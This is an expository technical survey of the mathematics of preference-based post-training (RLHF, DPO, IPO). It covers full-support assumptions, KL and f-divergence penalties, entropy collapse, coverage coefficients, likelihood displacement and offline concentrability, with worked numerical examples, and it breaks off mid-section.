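# Alignment guarantees that assume full support, and training that makes policies nearly deterministic

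## What support, entropy and coverage mean

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of writing, then train it further to give answers people want. This second stage, called post-training, includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

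Researchers have proved theorems about how many comparisons post-training needs, how far the trained model can drift, and how close it comes to the best model available. Many of these theorems assume that some distribution has full support. A distribution's support is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero, so full support means that every possible response has at least a little probability. Often the theorem also requires that these probabilities not be too small. Training, however, often concentrates most of a model's probability on a few responses to a prompt, and sometimes nearly all of it on one.

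The assumption of full support sometimes contradicts training that makes policies nearly deterministic. In other cases, training doesn't affect the guarantee, because the theorem is about one distribution and training concentrates a different one. Telling these cases apart requires a few definitions.

### Policies, preferences and rewards

Theorists treat a language model as a policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over complete responses $y$. The model writes token by token, but Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard set-up counts the whole response as a single action with a single reward. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on what the model just wrote.

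A second model matters almost as much. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a fixed model that training penalises the policy for leaving, and it is often the model that wrote the responses people compared. In the version that Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, analyse, the reference policy produces two responses to each prompt and a judge marks the better one. The usual assumption about the judge is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward $r^\star(x,y)$, and

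$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^\star(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^\star(x,y_1)} + e^{r^\star(x,y_2)}}.$$

Only the difference in reward matters. A response one unit better than its rival wins 73% of the time.

Nobody observes $r^\star$. Developers fit an estimate of it, the reward model $\hat r$, to the recorded comparisons, and then look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

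The second term is the KL penalty, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. The penalty is included because $\hat r$ is reliable only on responses similar to those people compared. Without it, the policy can come to produce responses that $\hat r$ scores far too high, so that true quality falls while the learned reward keeps rising (overoptimization). Other penalties have gone in and out of use, but Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this one in 2026.

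### Entropy, divergences and coverage

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$, leaving out the prompt for brevity. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that always gives the same response has entropy zero. The exponential $e^{H}$ is easier to picture because it is the number of sides on a fair die with the same entropy. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses it as the effective number of responses. A policy can have full support and almost no entropy, for example if it gives one response 99.9999% of the time and spreads the remaining probability over all the others.

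The remaining measures compare two distributions. Each is an average of some function of the ratio $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which is how many times as likely a response $y$ is under the policy as under the reference.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of such a ratio, and it comes in two directions. The penalty above uses reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages $\log w$ over the policy's own responses. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, averages $-\log w$ over the reference's responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Importance of Online Data* that measuring reverse KL takes fresh samples from the model in training, while forward KL needs only samples from the reference.

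The two directions also treat a dropped response very differently. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, notes that forward KL goes to infinity when the policy's probability for a response falls to zero and the other distribution's does not, while that response contributes nothing to reverse KL. Reverse KL still penalizes the policy for dropping responses, because their probability moves to other responses and raises $w$ for those. *TMPO* therefore goes a little too far in concluding that a policy can collapse "without penalty" under reverse KL.

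Reverse and forward KL are both f-divergences, which average $f(w)$ over the reference's responses for some convex function $f$. Choosing $f(w) = w\log w$ gives reverse KL, $f(w) = -\log w$ gives forward KL, and $f(w) = \tfrac12 (w-1)^2$ gives the χ² divergence (some definitions omit the factor of ½).

The coverage coefficient is simply the average of $w$ under the policy:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = 1 + 2\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

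The coverage coefficient equals 1 when the policy matches the reference. A large value means that the policy often produces responses that are rare in the data.

### Four responses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A to D, with reference probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01.

| Policy | Entropy (nats) | Reverse KL | Forward KL | χ² | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
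| The reference itself | 1.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always A | 0 | 0.69 | infinite | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always D | 0 | 4.6 | infinite | 49.5 | 100 |
| All four equally | 1.39 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

"Always A" and "always D" are equally deterministic, and their coverage coefficients differ by a factor of fifty. Determinism is cheap on a common response and dear on a rare one. An identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states shows where the difference comes from:

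$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

So a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a bonus for responses that have high probability under the reference. Neither deterministic policy gets any entropy bonus, but only "always D" also scores low on the second term, because D has low probability under the reference.

The last row shows that coverage does not measure diversity. The uniform policy has the highest entropy in the table but a worse coverage coefficient than "always A", because it gives D a quarter of the time. Its reverse KL is about the same as that of "always A" (0.65 against 0.69), yet its coefficient is more than three times as large. The coefficient averages the probability ratio itself, so the large ratio at D affects it much more than it affects the KL, which averages the ratio's logarithm.

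Theorems use $C(\pi)$ because it limits how much larger the reward error can be under $\pi$ than under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ times the root-mean-square error under the reference. Suppose a reward model is exactly right on responses A, B and C and wrong by 1.0 on D, which the reference gives one time in a hundred. Its root-mean-square error under the reference is only 0.1. A policy that always gives D has $C(\pi) = 100$ and an average error of 1.0, which is ten times as large and so reaches the bound. Huang, Zhan and colleagues build their method on this property of the χ² divergence.

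### What length does to the numbers

Real responses are long, and a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the reference gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole response has probability $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 in 10 billion. A policy that always gives that response has a coverage coefficient of about 1.4 billion, but its reverse KL is only about 21 nats.

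A probability of 0.9 per token is a high estimate. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how predictable a small model found reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, the larger model it was distilled from. On competition problems that the small model could solve, its typical (geometric mean) probability per token was between 0.72 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, a 200-token response has a probability of roughly 8 in a million billion.

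$C$ becomes huge only when responses are long and the policy is also nearly deterministic. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 20% of the time, in an enormous number of different wordings, and compare two policies that are always right. One drops the wrong answers and keeps every correct wording in its old proportion, so $w$ is 5 on every response it gives, and $C$ is 5. The other always gives the same 200-token correct answer, and its $C$ is above a billion. When the policy and the reference are both spread over many responses, the ratio of their probabilities can be moderate even though each probability is tiny.

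*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments on a graph-reasoning task. The KL divergence between a trained model and the distribution that generated its training data grew in proportion to sequence length. The coverage profile, which is the share of the data distribution's responses that are at least $N$ times as likely under that distribution as under the model, did not grow. For large $N$, it was also better than KL at predicting whether $N$ attempts would include a success. KL is the mean of the log-ratio between the two distributions, while the profile describes the tail of that ratio, which contains the responses that are much less likely under the model.

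Entropy accumulates over tokens too, which makes "nearly deterministic" ambiguous. Yang and colleagues divide a response's entropy by its length and take the exponential, which gives a branching factor, the effective number of options per token. They found that alignment training cuts this factor two to five times overall, and from as much as 12 to 1.2 at the opening positions. A factor of 1.2 sustained for 200 tokens would still leave about 7 quadrillion effective responses, though many of them may differ only in phrasing. Wu and colleagues found models whose average entropy per token rose during training while the entropy of their final answers fell, so anyone reporting entropy collapse (a large fall in entropy during training) needs to state which entropy fell.

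### Formal and effective support

Language models turn raw scores into token probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has positive probability at every step, and so does every finite response. A softmax policy therefore has full support in the formal sense both before and after training, even if its entropy collapses severely.

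This makes full support a very weak property. If a question's correct answers have total probability $s$, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-s)^n$. For response D above, 100 samples give a 63% chance. If the only acceptable answer were the 200-token response from the length calculation, 16,384 samples, the most that Wu and colleagues used, would give a chance of about 1 in 87,000. They describe such responses as "effectively invisible under finite sampling". The useful notion is effective support, the set of responses likely enough to appear within a realistic number of samples. This set has no exact boundary, and it grows as more samples are drawn.

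Confusing the two leads to claims that are true but more reassuring than they should be. A corollary in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* is an example. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so a reference with full support yields an optimum with full support. The paper's conclusion is that the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". But the policy can be deterministic for any practical purpose while every response keeps a nonzero probability. If A has reward 1, the other three responses have reward 0, and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives A 99.995% of the time, and D falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1.1 million.

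Sampling software can, however, set a token's probability to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If A to D were tokens, top-p sampling at 0.95 would keep A, B and C and never produce D. A pipeline that truncates in this way trains on samples from a distribution without full support, even though the network's own distribution has it. Changing the temperature, which rescales the scores before the softmax, leaves every token possible. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, surveyed training frameworks and published recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed how they sampled during training, 7 drew responses from a truncated or rescaled distribution and did not correct for it.

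### Whose support?

A theorem that assumes support may mean any of three distributions.

Full support may refer to the reference policy and the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues assume that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives every response positive probability, which they say loses no generality. This is reasonable for a softmax model, but the difficulty remains in the size of $C$, which measures how small those probabilities are. Bounds of this type differ in whether the data must cover every policy the learner might choose or only the one it is compared with. Song and colleagues also use separate notation for the reference policy and the source of the compared responses, since the responses may come from another model. In that case, the reward model's accuracy depends on the distribution of compared responses, while the KL penalty depends on the reference policy.

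Coverage may also refer to the policy in training. Online methods learn from responses the current policy produces, so they can't learn from a response it has stopped producing. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that with rewards of 0 or 1, the basic gradient estimate is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. The paper's measure, response coverage, is the expected number of attempts the policy needs to give an optimal response, averaged over prompts. For each prompt, this number is one divided by the policy's probability of giving an optimal response. If D is the best response in the example, response coverage is 100 for the reference and 1.1 million for the near-deterministic optimum. Response coverage has the studied policy's probability in the denominator, whereas the coverage coefficient has it in the numerator,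 divided by the reference's probability.

It may also mean the theoretical optimum, the policy that training would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. This optimum has the same support as the reference policy if training uses a KL penalty, but it can put all its probability on a single response if there is no penalty. These facts don't determine which policy an actual training run produces.

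Entropy collapse affects the policy being trained, so it directly threatens theorems that need that policy to keep producing a range of responses. It doesn't directly threaten theorems about offline data, because it doesn't change responses that have already been recorded. If the reference policy generated the dataset last month, D still makes up about one in a hundred of those responses, however narrow the trained policy has since become.

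That separation lasts only while the reference and the data stay fixed, and developers often replace them. Lambert notes that the reference can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. He also describes how DeepSeek built a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples for its R1 model by sampling from a reinforcement-learning checkpoint close to convergence and filtering the results. Suppose the policy that gives D once in 1.1 million responses becomes the next reference. The coverage coefficient of the policy "always D" then rises from 100 to 1.1 million, and a new dataset of ordinary size will not contain D. The harm comes from using a model as the reference after it has almost stopped giving D. Huang, Jiang and colleagues recommend resetting the reference repeatedly, provided that a strong penalty keeps each round of training from going that far.

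## Where direct preference optimization needs positive probabilities

Ordinary RLHF fits a reward model, then trains the policy against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged the two stages with a method called DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons with a simple classification loss. DPO relies on a formula that turns a policy into a reward function by dividing by probabilities and taking their logarithms.

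### From a reward to a policy and back

Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. With the penalty written out, the KL-penalised objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The reference probability is already in a denominator here. If the policy gives a response that has zero probability under the reference, the penalty is infinite, so the optimum stays inside the reference's support. Now define

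$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the logarithm of this definition gives an expression for $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, valid wherever that probability is positive. Substitute it into the objective, and the reward terms cancel, leaving

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r) + \beta\log Z.$$

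$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are identical. So $\pi_r$ is the optimum.

DPO runs this formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

The formula gives a finite reward for $y$ only if the policy and the reference both give $y$ positive probability. If the reference gives $y$ zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward of $y$ is, so nobody can recover that reward from the policy. If only the policy's probability is zero, the formula returns minus infinity.

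Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function can be written as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, up to a constant for each prompt. In the main text they state the theorem "under mild assumptions", and in the appendix they specify that $\beta$ and the reference probability of every answer to every prompt must be positive. A softmax model gives every answer a positive probability, so "mild" is fair in the formal sense.

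The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences in reward matter. Since $\beta\log Z$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the optimum and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss,

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

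averaged over comparisons. Here $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The theorem needs a positive reference probability for every possible response, while the loss involves only the two responses in each comparison. Most of DPO's difficulties with support come from that mismatch.

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. In the earlier example, A has reward 1, the other responses have reward 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. At the near-deterministic optimum, the log-ratios are 0.69 for A and −9.31 for D, so their difference times $\beta$ is 1, which matches the true reward gap. But 0.93 of that gap comes from the fall in D's probability. A can contribute at most $\beta\log(1/0.5) \approx 0.07$, because its reference probability is 0.5 and its probability can't rise above 1.

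When a policy is this concentrated, its implicit reward depends almost entirely on the probabilities of responses it almost never gives. If A's reward were 2 instead of 1, the optimal policy would give D about once in 24 billion responses instead of once in 1.1 million. A few thousand samples from either policy would probably all be A, even though one implies twice the reward gap of the other. Formal support is enough for the formula because the network can compute these tiny probabilities without sampling. If the probabilities of B, C and D were exactly zero, all three would have an implicit reward of minus infinity, and the implicit reward could no longer rank them.

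### Penalties that act as a barrier

The KL penalty is one of several that make this inversion possible. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replaced it with a general f-divergence and worked out when the same trick goes through. The constraint $\pi(y) \ge 0$ now needs attention, and it brings in a multiplier $\alpha(y) \ge 0$ for each response. At the optimum,

$$r(y) = \beta f'\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) + \lambda - \alpha(y), \qquad \alpha(y)\,\pi(y) = 0.$$

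The constant $\lambda$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The multiplier $\alpha(y)$ depends on the response. It is zero for any response with positive probability, but it can be positive for a response with zero probability. In that case it does not cancel, and the policy no longer determines the reward.

Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the reference is positive everywhere, that $f'$ is invertible, and that zero lies outside the domain of $f'$. The last condition rules out solutions to the equation above with $\pi(y) = 0$. For the KL penalty, $f'(w)$ goes to minus infinity as $w$ approaches zero. Raising a response's probability from zero then reduces the penalty at an unbounded rate, which outweighs any finite loss of reward. The optimal policy therefore gives positive probability to every response that the reference supports.

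| Penalty | $f'(w)$ | Value as $w \to 0$ | Barrier at zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\log w + 1$ | $-\infty$ | Yes |
| Forward KL | $-1/w$ | $-\infty$ | Yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{2w}{1+w}$ | $-\infty$ | Yes |
| χ² | $w - 1$ | $-1$ | No |
| Total variation | $-\tfrac12$ below $w=1$, $+\tfrac12$ above | $-\tfrac12$ | No |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The χ² penalty that Huang, Zhan and colleagues use includes a KL term, which restores the barrier against zero probabilities.

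*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that $f$ be convex. It proves that, for a continuous $f$ with a continuous derivative away from zero and a limit for $f'$ at zero, the DPO derivation works if and only if that limit is minus infinity. The proof uses the fact that the derivation works exactly when every optimal policy gives every response positive probability. The positive-probability requirement therefore applies to the theoretical optimum, which inherits its support from the reference policy.

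We can infer little from a barrier at zero about how concentrated the policy becomes above zero. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, using only penalties that have the barrier. Reverse KL gave an alignment accuracy of 67.2% and an entropy of 12.25. Jensen–Shannon gave similar results, with an accuracy of 66.8% and an entropy of 12.31. Forward KL gave the most diverse responses, with an entropy of 13.01, but an accuracy of only 54.3%. All of these penalties have optima with full support, so the differences in diversity must come from something other than the barrier.

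### When a preference is certain

The barrier outweighs any finite reward. Bradley–Terry rewards, however, become infinite when one response always wins. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write DPO's optimum in a form that makes the problem easy to see. If $p$ is the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

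The last factor is how much the optimum changes the odds between the two responses:

| Preference for the winner | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 58 |
| 80% | 4 | 16 | 1.05 million |
| 99% | 99 | 9,801 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the case in the bottom row. If $y_w$ always wins, the reward gap has to be infinite, and the loser's probability at the optimum is zero however strong the KL penalty $\beta$ is. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default. At that setting, the fairly ordinary preference in the 80% row changes the odds a million-fold, so the policy is nearly deterministic between the two responses even though the preference is far from certain.

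True preferences are rarely certain, but small samples often make them look certain. Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people prefer 80% of the time but that wins every recorded comparison. With only one comparison per pair, the observed frequency is always 0% or 100%. In the 80% case, the recorded winner is the less preferred response one time in five, and the optimum then gives the better response zero probability. This reasoning assumes that each response's probability can change independently. A neural network shares parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar prompts should restrain it somewhat, but the DPO loss doesn't guarantee this.

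According to Azar and colleagues, ordinary RLHF suffers less from this because its separate reward model underfits the preference data. Fitting unanimous labels perfectly would require infinite rewards, but a regularised network gives finite ones, which the KL penalty can still counteract. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses that protection, though stopping training early restores some of it. The gradient of the DPO loss shrinks as the gap in implicit reward grows, falling below 1% of its maximum weight at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero. A run that stops after a few passes over the data therefore stays well short of an infinite gap.

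Azar and colleagues' own remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. When Bradley–Terry holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. On that scale, going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning is worth as much as going from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the chance of winning itself, against responses drawn from the data distribution $\mu$. That chance can't exceed one, so the KL penalty keeps its force. For a single comparison the loss is

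$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5. Training pushes the odds between winner and loser to $e^5 \approx 148$ times their reference value, and going further increases the loss. Suppose A always beats B, C and D, and those three tie with one another. IPO's optimum then gives A 99.3% of the time and D about once in 7,500 responses. This is an improvement on DPO, which would give D zero probability, but the policy still has little diversity.

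IPO's uniqueness theorem assumes that the data distribution and the reference have the same support, and it covers only policies that share that support. Under these conditions, the loss averaged over the whole population of comparisons has exactly one minimum. In the proof, the loss is a quadratic function of the policy's logits, the scores that go into the softmax. It has a squared difference for every pair of responses, weighted by how often $\mu$ produces that pair. If every weight is positive, the only change to the logits that preserves every difference is adding the same constant to all of them, which doesn't change the policy.

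If a response is removed from $\mu$, its weights become zero and its logit is unconstrained. Truncated sampling has this effect when it keeps a response like D out of the dataset.

Papers disagree about how much IPO guarantees. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) says the squared loss keeps the policy regularised towards the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only the ratio between winner and loser, and that the optimum isn't unique when there are too few comparisons. The 2024 paper is right when the data connect all the responses, but real datasets compare only a handful of responses per prompt, so the 2023 paper's description is more accurate for them.

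### Different policies with equal loss

DPO has the same weakness, which *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) analyses in detail. The paper's method learns from comparisons between stretches of behaviour, such as a robot's movements. DPO is the special case in which each stretch is a single action and both start from the same state. Suppose there are three actions, and the data compare only the first two, which win equally often. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimises the loss, but so does one with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly chooses an action that appears nowhere in the data.

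If the labels never conflict, the loss approaches its minimum as the losing action's probability goes to zero. Hejna and colleagues give the policy with probabilities 1, 0, 0 as the optimum, and note that some implied rewards are then infinite. By the same reasoning, a policy with probabilities 0.001, 0, 0.999 does just as well, because labels that never conflict push the loser's probability to zero without requiring the winner's to rise.

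Their general argument puts the comparisons into a matrix with one row per comparison and one column per action. Each row has a positive entry for the winner, a negative one for the loser and zeros elsewhere. The loss depends on the log-probabilities only through their products with these rows, so any change that preserves the products also preserves the loss. There are usually far more possible actions than comparisons, so many such changes exist. The policy's probabilities must still add up to one, but unseen actions can take up any probability the recorded ones lose.

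The same thing happens in the four-response example. Suppose the data compare only A and B, people prefer A 80% of the time, and $\beta = 0.5$. The DPO loss is lowest when A is about 27 times as likely as B. One such policy gives A 77% of the time, B 3%, C 19% and D 1%. Another gives D 99% of the time and keeps A about 27 times as likely as B within the remaining 1%. The two policies have the same loss, but their coverage coefficients are about 1.4 and 98, respectively.

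The KL-penalised objective itself would not treat these two policies as equals, because it assigns each response a definite reward and penalises the whole distribution. The problem is that comparisons between A and B carry no information about the rewards of C and D. Which policy a real run reaches depends on where it starts, how the network generalises and when training stops. (How much data a guarantee requires is the subject of the next section.)

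Hejna and colleagues propose breaking the tie by multiplying the losing response's log-probability by a number between 0 and 1. Raising the probabilities of both recorded responses by the same factor, which previously had no effect on the loss, now lowers it. Among otherwise equal policies, those that keep more probability on the recorded responses therefore have a lower loss. They tested this on simulated robot control rather than on language models.

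### When the chosen response also loses probability

Equal-loss policies matter in practice because training can drift towards them. Researchers have repeatedly observed DPO lowering the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. This is usually called likelihood displacement, and Pipano and colleagues cite eleven papers in connection with it. DPO's loss falls as long as the rejected response's probability declines faster than the chosen one's, and the probability that both responses lose moves to other responses.

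*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that direct preference optimization can move probability from preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. When the training is meant to make a model refuse unsafe prompts, this shift can make the model less safe.

Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the loss itself. They show that the DPO loss is also the correct loss for a different objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, moving probability to an unseen response costs nothing. Let $R$ be the highest reward among unseen responses, and suppose a recorded response has reward $r \le R$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(w) = (r-R)/\beta$, and for the KL penalty this means

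$$w = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = e^{-1-(R-r)/\beta}.$$

So every such response, including the winners, falls to at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the best unseen response is better by 1, each such response falls to about 0.0017% of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues consider the condition mild, since a prompt typically has two recorded responses and a vast number of unseen ones, at least one of which is probably better. The argument establishes that the loss is compatible with displacement, but not that gradient descent will lead to a displaced policy rather than another with equal loss.

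Huang, Zhan and colleagues come closer to showing that DPO must move probability away from the recorded responses. In their example, the set of available policies is limited, as it is for any real network. Fitting the comparisons then forces DPO to extrapolate, and it wrongly assigns high rewards to responses outside the data. Every recorded response ends up below its reference probability. With the same parameters, their χ²-based method raises the probability of the good response.

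*Unintentional Unalignment* attributes the problem to the data instead, particularly to pairs whose chosen and rejected responses are similar. Intuitively, an update that lowers the probability of one response tends to lower the probability of a similar one too. The paper derives a score for this effect, based on the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two responses, and reports that removing the highest-scoring pairs can prevent the loss of alignment.

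The flatness of the loss alone doesn't easily explain that result. Removing comparisons can only increase the number of policies that fit the remaining ones equally well, so if having many such policies were the whole problem, filtering should make displacement worse. More likely, the missing constraints make displacement possible, and the way updates spread through the network determines whether it happens and which responses gain probability.

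Pipano and colleagues propose changing the penalty. The KL penalty's function, $w\log w$, is lowest at $w = 1/e$, which is where the 37% comes from. They look for a function that is lowest at $w = 1$ or above and still has the barrier at zero. The χ² function meets only the first condition, and KL meets only the second. Their choice, $\tfrac12(\log w)^2$, meets both, and the resulting method, SquaredPO, works like DPO with a $\beta$ that grows as a response's probability falls. When the best unseen response is better by 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a recorded response would keep about 17% of its reference probability instead of 0.0017%. It would still lose probability, so "displacement-resistant", their term for such functions, does not mean that displacement is eliminated. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, they found that SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed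 competitively with DPO.

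## How much of the response space the data must cover

Coverage conditions specify which responses the data must include, and how often, for a theorem to guarantee a good policy. Most of these conditions come from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn from a fixed dataset without trying new actions.

### From error on the data to error under a policy

The compared responses come from a distribution $\mu$, often the reference policy. The reward model's error on a response $y$ is $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r^\star(y)$, and fitting makes this error small on average under $\mu$. A response that $\mu$ almost never produces barely affects that average, so the reward model can be badly wrong about it and still do well on held-out comparisons.

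To find the error under another policy $\pi$, multiply and divide by $\mu(y)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)^2] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y)^2 \le \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} \times \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[e(y)^2].$$

This step, a change of measure, gives no bound if $\pi$ produces responses that $\mu$ never produces, and a poor bound if $\pi$ often produces responses that $\mu$ rarely produces. Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, so theorists usually apply the step to pairs of responses in RLHF.

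Which policies does the step have to work for? Let $J$ be the KL-penalised objective under the true reward, $\pi^\star$ the policy that maximises it, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises the same objective under $\hat r$. Swapping one reward for the other leaves the KL terms unchanged, and $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^\star$ under $\hat r$, so

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[r^\star - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^\star].$$

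*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) starts its offline analysis from a version of this inequality. The first term on the right measures how much the reward model undervalues the best policy, and it stays small if the data cover $\pi^\star$. The second measures how much the reward model overvalues $\hat\pi$, the policy that training selects. Nobody knows $\hat\pi$ before training, so a guarantee made then has to hold for every policy that training might select.

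### All-policy and single-policy concentrability

The concentrability coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under the data distribution $\mu$, $C^\pi = \max_y \pi(y)/\mu(y)$. The coverage coefficient averages this ratio rather than taking its maximum, and the two agree when $\pi$ is deterministic and $\mu$ is the reference. All-policy concentrability requires $C^\pi$ to be moderate for every candidate policy, while single-policy concentrability requires this only for the comparator, the policy the learner is meant to match.

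In the four-response example, if every policy is a candidate, the all-policy coefficient is 100 because one candidate always gives D. If A is the best response, the single-policy coefficient is 2. Making D a one-in-a-million response would raise the all-policy coefficient to a million but barely change the single-policy coefficient.

Early theory mostly assumed that the data covered all policies. Song and colleagues trace this condition to Munos and Szepesvári's 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration, a classic method for learning from recorded experience. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) call such assumptions prohibitive in practice when there are many states and actions. They and others replaced these assumptions with pessimism, which lowers an option's score in proportion to how uncertain its reward is given the data.

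*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows why this is necessary even when the data look excellent. Suppose the best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and accounts for 990 of 1,000 observations. Ten other actions appear once each, and each gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gave a reward of 1, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average will usually pick a bad one. The paper proves that, for any sample size of 500 or more, there is a problem of this kind in which such a learner's expected reward falls almost 0.3 short of the best action's, even though the best action makes up over 90% of the data.

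Their remedy subtracts a penalty from each average that shrinks with the number of observations $N(a)$:

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

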